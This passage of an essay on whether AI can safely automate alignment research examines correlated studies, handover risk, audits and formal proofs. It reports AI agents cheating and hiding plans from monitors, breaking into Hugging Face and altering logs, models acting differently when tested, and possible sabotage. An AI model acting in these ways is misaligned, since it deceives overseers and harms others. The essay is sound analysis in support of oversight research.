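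Errors could also spread from one study to the next. Human researchers invented "performance gap recovered", the score that AI agents later learned to raise in the weak-to-strong experiments. If an agent invented a measure with a hidden flaw, the flaw would carry over into every later study in which agents or people tried to improve their score on that measure.

### Ten studies and ten handovers

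An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose that a new AI system is dangerous and that ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

That is about one in ten million. Now suppose that all the studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that they all miss the danger if it is. The chance becomes:

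0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 10%

It is now about a million times as likely that every study misses the danger. Each study misses it 28% of the time instead of 20%, so a reviewer who examined the studies one by one might see little cause for alarm.

Ignoring this difference would badly distort a safety assessment. Suppose people initially thought the system had a 50% chance of being dangerous, and all ten studies found nothing. If the studies never raise false alarms, independent results would lower the chance of danger to about one in ten million, but results that shared the assumption would lower it only to about 9%. Ten more studies that shared the assumption would barely change that figure. A single study that did not rely on the assumption would cut it to about 2%, even if that study had a 20% chance of missing the danger.

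Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", one theory of why AI agents behave as they do, is correct. The papers might also share a technique or a set of human reviewers with the same bias. Some of these links are easy to find, but others may not show up even if someone compares the papers two at a time. For example, three studies could each fail half the time, and each pair could fail together a quarter of the time, just as independent studies would. All three could still fail together a quarter of the time, when they would do so only an eighth of the time if they were independent.

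The links can also change suddenly. Many studies might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If a new agent learned to do so, all those studies would become unreliable at once, including some that had been right about every earlier agent.

A company could avoid some of this by basing its assessment on a few important studies, but if an agent chose them, people would have to trust its judgement about which were important. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think these may help, but the diagrams can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of. Debate was not designed for this problem, since it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, and a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and overlapping estimates.

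Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it showed. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to read. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, good replacements would probably reproduce it.

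With studies, one success is enough to reveal a danger. A chain of generations is less forgiving, because every handover has to work. If each of ten handovers is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If each handover has a 98% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed rises to 82%. For a 95% chance overall, the company would need about 99.5% for each handover. Halving the gap between generations doubles the number of handovers, so it makes the chain safer only if it more than halves the risk of each one.

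The 60% figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every handover is 95% reliable, however many have already succeeded. If most of the risk came from one assumption behind all ten handovers, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the whole chain might have close to a 95% chance of success. Shared assumptions, which weaken a set of studies, can therefore make a chain safer than the simple calculation implies. But later handovers could be riskier because the systems are harder to judge. People might also recover from a failed handover if they noticed it in time, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about failures that nobody would notice.

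### Which research can people still judge?

Some kinds of alignment research are easier to check than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that people should be especially optimistic about automating the parts they can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating the field safely.

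Carlsmith separates three kinds of research. In "number go up" work, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users, a score shows whether a method has succeeded. In what he calls normal science, which includes much of biology and physics and a lot of AI alignment work, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has no such test, so people rely on thinking and argument to reach a view. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of judging this kind of work fairly weak, because disagreements last so long.

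Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot check a physics textbook line by line may still trust it because they know how its authors work. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may have much less for an AI system. They would then have to rely more on evaluating the work itself, and they might not be able to do that well enough even with AI assistance. He points out that a huge team of untrained online workers would probably be unable to evaluate new string theory research, even if they could split it into small tasks and listen to AI systems debate it.

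His plan is to automate experimental alignment research first. AI researchers could then run a great many experiments on oversight methods, the inner workings of models and ways to detect scheming. The results would help people judge conceptual work later. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as the best human experts will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

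Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about much of this. He accepts that any adequate safety case for such a researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden errors at that step. The two sides disagree mainly about how far people could get before such an error mattered. Carlsmith's plan seems reasonable for producing better tools, but people would still have to make a judgement before each handover.

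A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that ordinary science depends on conceptual work more than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had tried to find out how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and got very different figures. Anyone using those figures would first have to work out what each experiment had really measured. If experimental research is full of judgements like this, less of it may be safe to automate than Carlsmith's categories suggest.

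Commercial demand is a reason to expect progress. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or plan products will have to evaluate work that is hard to score, and their methods might carry over to alignment. Carlsmith warns that this could happen too late, after AI has begun to speed up its own development. In the same LessWrong discussion, he calls it very possible that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than research on making it safe. For the chain to work, somebody would then have to hold back each new generation until the assessment was ready.

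Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do this research might not scheme, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they did scheme, he would first look for another plan. People might still use these systems temporarily, for work that humans could check very thoroughly, while looking for a way to rule out scheming in later systems. This option depends on strong checks of the research itself, so it suits experiments much better than conceptual work.

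### Automated research on ten known faults

The best evidence so far about automated alignment research comes from tasks whose results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known faults. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests, and the agents searched for improvements for up to two days.

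The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Because the agents never saw the questions in any of the tests, these results are good evidence that the methods worked, at least for the faults the tests measured.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

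The study provides little evidence on whether people can judge AI research, because people did not judge the results. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a test could show whether a method worked. They used their own judgement earlier, when they selected the tests and read roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each. They also had the agents describe every method in a short paper before seeing its score, so that people could follow what the agents had done and the agents could not invent an explanation afterwards. But the study did not measure how well readers understood these papers or whether they could find mistakes in them.

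Even with clear scores, some effects were easy to miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general ability. But the winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 percentage points. These drops passed the check because it used too few questions to detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

An automated monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the detected cheating produced a winning method. The true rate depends on how much the monitor missed, and it may have shared the agents' blind spots because the agents, the reviewer that approved their code and the model that confirmed the cheating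 were all Claude Opus 4.8. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of correlation, although there is no evidence that it hid anything important here.

In the experiment closest to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 versus 156 on Epoch AI's index of general ability). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best one gave the early model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

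This result is encouraging for a small step, but it covers only part of what a handover would involve. The early model already had some alignment training, and people chose the ten faults. The score came from the same type of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve on. Sonnet 5 also didn't have to decide whether the new model was safe to release, or whether people would be able to judge the new model's later research.

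## What evidence is left past that point, and can the claim be tested?

Some failures would still come to light even if people could no longer judge a system's work and had no other AI system they trusted to judge it for them. The owner of a stolen file may notice the theft, and a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician can follow. How much of that judgment such evidence could replace depends on which failures it catches.

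### Failures that hurt someone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was discovered because Hugging Face noticed an intruder, not because OpenAI checked the agents' work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals, and that AI models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

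The dates below come from three accounts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the early warnings, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates of the break-in, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes what OpenAI did afterwards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
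| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI staff let the test continue |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data |
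| 19 July | One of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to identify its own agents. Even the alert on 19 July may have been about something else, because Axios reports that agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems that day. When OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility, it said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team may have discovered the link to OpenAI internally, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

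OpenAI missed this failure but could have detected it. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) also claims that the guardrails on its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. It had switched them off to measure what the models could do.

The break-in was much weaker evidence of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research disagreed in August, after studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. According to Forlini, they found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had also altered records of their actions. If nobody had been able to follow the agents' reasoning, Hugging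 Face would still have known about the break-in, but the first explanation might never have been corrected.

Finding one failure also helped people find others. OpenAI found in its review that the agents had used accounts on four other services and that models had used a few more accounts in other tests. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

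In this case, the harm fell on a single organisation that kept good records and was watching for intruders. Harm spread thinly over many people is much harder to notice. Leaded petrol did both kinds of harm. In 1924, several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning, and newspapers reported it within days. The damage to people who breathed exhaust fumes took decades to establish. Most countries began phasing out leaded petrol only in the 1970s or later, and the last one stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

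Suppose a pollutant lowers every exposed child's score on an intelligence test by three points, and scores have a standard deviation of 15. No parent or teacher would notice. Researchers comparing exposed and unexposed children would need about 390 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If every child had the same exposure, there would be no unexposed group to compare, and testing more children would not help.

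An AI assistant that gave millions of people slightly worse financial advice could cause harm that goes unnoticed, because each loss would look like bad luck. Regulators might detect the harm by comparing the assistant's users with similar people who used something else, but that comparison would be difficult if almost everyone relied on the same few models.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a way to detect errors before they cause harm. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

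Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third of the results had formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results had them in late November. OpenAI had promised to add more, which may explain the increase, but the two articles may have counted results differently.

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against fixed rules. No one has to understand the idea behind the proof to check it, so a mathematician can rely on a proof that is far too long to read. A false argument is also no more likely to pass the check because it is persuasive.

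People still have to check what the computer has proved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that the code may contain added assumptions or a gap marked as unfinished. Both are fairly easy to look for, but it is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

For example, suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. By mistake, they write a statement about even numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true and the computer will accept a very short proof of it. The mistake is obvious here, but a statement in modern mathematics may depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in one of them could be just as damaging. Even so, reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less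 work than reading the proof.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked formal proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the formal proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the formal proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The result is therefore probably right, but the computer did not check the argument in the paper.

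Mathematicians have had less reassurance about the manuscripts without formal proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct problems ranging from proofs to citations. OpenAI says in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

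Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the count covers only those with problems that somebody had noticed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, was still unverified in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

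Computers can now check much more mathematics than they could a year ago. Quanta reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks in May was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it had worked. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same job in 30 hours.

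Formalising proofs also reveals errors that people missed in their own papers. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spanning tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. It says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. It is encouraging that the errors that survived expert review did not undermine the result. But this is weaker evidence about the work of AI trained for human approval, because the mathematicians who wrote the papers were trying to be right and others had used their work for years.

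Formal proof cannot settle whether a model is aligned unless someone can state precisely what alignment requires. Researchers can write a formal specification for a sorting program, but nobody knows how to write one for an assistant that does what its users intend in every situation.

### Flaws that researchers put there

Researchers can study alignment without formally defining it by using model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw. They can test whether an audit detects the flaw or further training removes it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger suggests that model organisms may eventually provide the best evidence that a training method is safe. Developers would test the whole method on model organisms before using it on a system whose alignment they could not check.

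In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a model on invented documents listing several habits of an AI that flatters reward models. Further training taught the model some of these habits, and it then showed the others too, so the researchers had created a flaw that spread beyond the behaviour they directly trained.

It is still uncertain whether natural flaws resemble planted ones. A planted flaw is often clearly defined because somebody had to choose it, whereas a natural one may be a loose collection of habits like those Greenblatt describes. In a comment on Hubinger's essay, Garriga-Alonso says there is reason for optimism because detectors based on a model's internal activity worked on one deceptive model organism. But a similar detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their own model did little better than guessing.

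Researchers can make the comparison more realistic by planting the cause of a flaw instead of the flaw itself. For example, they can let a model learn to cheat on training tasks and see what else changes. Hubinger says such cheating has made models misaligned in other ways that nobody trained into them. He wants researchers to use the same approach to study training on long tasks, which worries him most. Until that problem appears naturally, nobody will know how closely the imitation matches it.

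Hubinger hopes that looking inside models will stay informative as they get better at acting aligned, but this is also unproven. He acknowledges that inspection may become harder if models develop concepts increasingly unlike human ones.

### What do today's models show?

The best case for optimism comes from tests of existing models. *Alignment is not solved* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in Anthropic's automated audits than the models released that May, and that Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. Earlier that year, Leike had been worried enough about misbehaviour to write an internal memo, which he now says did not age well.

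There is good evidence that most of the models' improvement on the audits was real, and not just a result of recognising that they were being tested. Leike's team found that one training dataset made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, so they removed it. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it should then have behaved worse. Instead, the finished model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned, though the team may have made other changes too. Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

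Garriga-Alonso thinks current systems have already refuted important parts of the older case for pessimism. Some pessimists expected AI to pass the human range of ability in minutes, but he thinks it will take 5 to 20 years. They also expected AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, whereas current models often behave like the people whose writing they learned from. He argues that these failed predictions should make people less confident in the rest of the theory. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment.

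Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned and does not think they are secretly very misaligned. But he argues that the evidence for this comes from the easy regime, where people can still read what models do and recognise the bad cases. He is worried by how exaggerated those cases have been. Blackmail looks to him like something a model learned from fictional AI villains, and he expects more capable models to imitate subtler characters. Garriga-Alonso doubts that they will, because no superintelligent system wrote any of the training data. He expects misaligned models to keep behaving badly in ways that people can verify.

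They also disagree about how much can be inferred about the next model from success with the current one. Hubinger expects the gap between successive models to widen because AI ability is growing exponentially. Another commenter replies that the gap looks roughly constant on Epoch AI's index of general ability and on ratings from comparisons of chatbots. Hubinger answers that METR's time horizons and AI revenue are both growing exponentially. Whether the evidence carries over depends on how much harder each new model's work is to check, which none of these figures measures.

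Garriga-Alonso also cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people did better with help from an unreliable model. Other commenters think this was because the people and the model had different strengths. In some transcripts, people corrected a model that had quoted the right passage from a story but misread it. If AI becomes better than people at every part of a task, people may have no strengths left to add.

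The July break-in, which happened after this exchange, makes the improvement of 2025 look less reliable. The agents cooperated in an attack and tried to conceal their cheating. But OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and given them some tasks that may have been impossible, so the incident is not a fair measure of how they behave in ordinary use. Investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, so the case fits Hubinger's description of the easy regime.

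He is less confident that such reasoning will remain useful. A model could sabotage a safety experiment by flipping a plus or minus sign, without needing to write down a plan. A commenter replies that if researchers cross-checked the work carefully, the model would have to reason a great deal to avoid getting caught. That may be true of an elaborate sabotage campaign, but a single wrong sign could pass for an honest mistake.

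### When should a clean record change a belief?

A clean record is good evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably have failed to produce one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence:

likelihood ratio = chance of a clean record if aligned ÷ chance of a clean record if misaligned

The updated odds that the model is aligned are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the prior odds are even and an aligned model would always pass the audit.

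| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of alignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, the audit provides no evidence, because both kinds of model always pass. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this case mathematically for models that receive some clue that they are being tested and can change their behaviour in response. If an aligned model and a misaligned one have the same chance of producing each possible set of test results, repeating the test will never distinguish them.

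Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to show that such behaviour is possible. The model complied when a prompt openly signalled a test but behaved differently when the signal was less direct. Since he built the model for this purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model. He accepts that tests can find real faults under the conditions they cover.

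In practice, people don't know whether a misaligned model would be easy or hard to catch. Suppose a new model passes an audit. Before the audit, people gave it a 50% chance of being aligned, a 40% chance of being misaligned in a way the audit catches nine times out of ten, and a 10% chance of being misaligned in a way the audit never catches.

| Possibility | Before the audit | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
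| Aligned | 50% | 78% |
| Misaligned in a way the audit usually catches | 40% | 6% |
| Misaligned in a way the audit never catches | 10% | 16% |

The clean record is very good news because it lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 50% to 22%. But it doesn't help distinguish an aligned model from one with a fault the audit cannot catch. An aligned model was five times as likely as one with such a fault before the audit, and it still is. Even an unlimited number of similar audits could not raise the chance of alignment above about 83%.

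This explains how Leike can be right to find the 2025 results encouraging while Hubinger is right that they leave a serious possibility open. They could agree about every audit and still disagree about the starting figure of 10%. More clean results from the same audit would not change that figure, though another kind of evidence might.

### Does the argument excuse any lack of evidence?

If seeing a model misbehave would make someone more worried that it is dangerous, seeing it behave well has to make them less worried, at least a little. Critics may object that pessimists make the mistake of counting both results as signs of danger, by saying that a model that behaves well is hiding the danger.

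The audit example shows why. Before the audit, there is a 36% chance that it will find misalignment, in which case people will be certain that the model is misaligned. There is a 64% chance that the model will pass, which will leave a 22% chance of misalignment. The average has to equal the original estimate:

0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 22% ≈ 50%

Someone who still put the chance of misalignment at 50% after the model passed would be ignoring part of the evidence. The argument about invisible failures doesn't depend on that estimate, because it concerns how well people can detect misalignment rather than how common it is. Similarly, the silence of a smoke alarm with a flat battery is no reason to think that the house is on fire. Researchers can test detection by planting errors to see whether reviewers find them, much as people can press a smoke alarm's button to see whether it works.

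The objection is fair against anyone who predicted obvious misbehaviour by now, saw less than expected, and then claimed that it must be hidden. It applies less to Hubinger, who in 2024 gave separate estimates for different routes to disaster. He estimated a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up a model's initial training on text would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment, and has since lowered that to 1 to 5%. He should also become less worried about training on long tasks, his main concern, if developers do much more of it and the models stay aligned, but he does not specify in his essay how much would change his mind.

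METR warns that a sharp fall in observed misbehaviour could make it more worried. This is reasonable, because the detection rate might have fallen instead of the misbehaviour itself. Evaluators should therefore measure the detection rate before they look at the number of failures, so that they can't choose afterwards how to interpret that number.

### Which forms of the claim can people test?

The general claim that some failures are impossible to detect can't be tested, because any failure people find was detectable, and finding none is consistent with the claim. The narrower claim that a particular program has such failures can sometimes be disproved, by having a computer prove that the program never violates its specification. The general claim is also a poor basis for deciding whether to use a particular system, because it includes no estimate of how common or harmful undetectable failures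 are.

Researchers can test more specific claims by waiting until the right answers are known. One such claim is that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when work is harder to check. OpenAI's manuscripts without formal proofs would make a good test. Mathematicians could spend a fixed amount of time on each one, record whether they thought it was correct, and rate how hard it was to check. Later, formal proofs and confirmed errors would show which verdicts were right.

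A detection rate that falls as papers get harder would support the claim, and a steady rate across a wide range of difficulty would count against it. The number of hidden errors would not be enough, because it can also rise when hard papers contain more errors. Suppose 10 of 100 easy papers are wrong and reviewers catch nine, while 30 of 100 hard papers are wrong and reviewers catch 27. The number of hidden errors rises from one to three, even though reviewers catch 90% in both groups.

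Some papers might remain unsettled, since failing to find a formal proof doesn't show that a result is false. If these were mostly the hardest papers, leaving them out would make the reviewers look better than they were, so the researchers would need to report them separately.

Other parts of the argument lead to different predictions.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
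|---|---|---|
| Errors missed in harder work are more serious | Late discoveries often overturn results | Late discoveries are mostly minor |
| Training for approval hides faults | People accept more wrong answers from large models after ordinary training | Large models show no such increase |
| Audits miss serious misalignment | Better tools find it in older models that passed | Repeated checks with better tools find little |
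| Tools tested on planted flaws miss natural ones | The tools detect far fewer natural flaws | They detect both kinds equally well |

There is already some evidence on the first two. Axiom's 96 minor errors are evidence against the first, at least for carefully reviewed mathematics written by humans. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the second for small models, though larger models might behave differently.

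The third prediction would be fairly easy to test if companies kept their old models. They could re-examine Opus 4.5 each year with any new tools. If several very different tools found nothing serious, people should become more confident in the original audits. Any faults they found would show what those audits had missed, in time to improve later ones.

Researchers could test the fourth by taking a natural flaw that was discovered by other means and checking whether their existing tools would have detected it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would be an obvious case. OpenAI says it has deactivated, encrypted and restricted access to the unreleased model involved, so outside researchers would need OpenAI's cooperation.

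Many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise will never have a known answer, but some include predictions that people can check. For example, an AI-written safety assessment might predict how often the next model will cheat on a new set of tasks. People could rate how convincing they find the assessment before anyone tests that model. If the assessments they trusted most were also the most accurate, even on difficult questions, that would be strong evidence against the argument in the cases where it is most worrying. If their trust stopped matching accuracy, this would warn developers before they relied on human approval for a more dangerous decision. The test could still miss a model that behaved as predicted only while people were measuring it.
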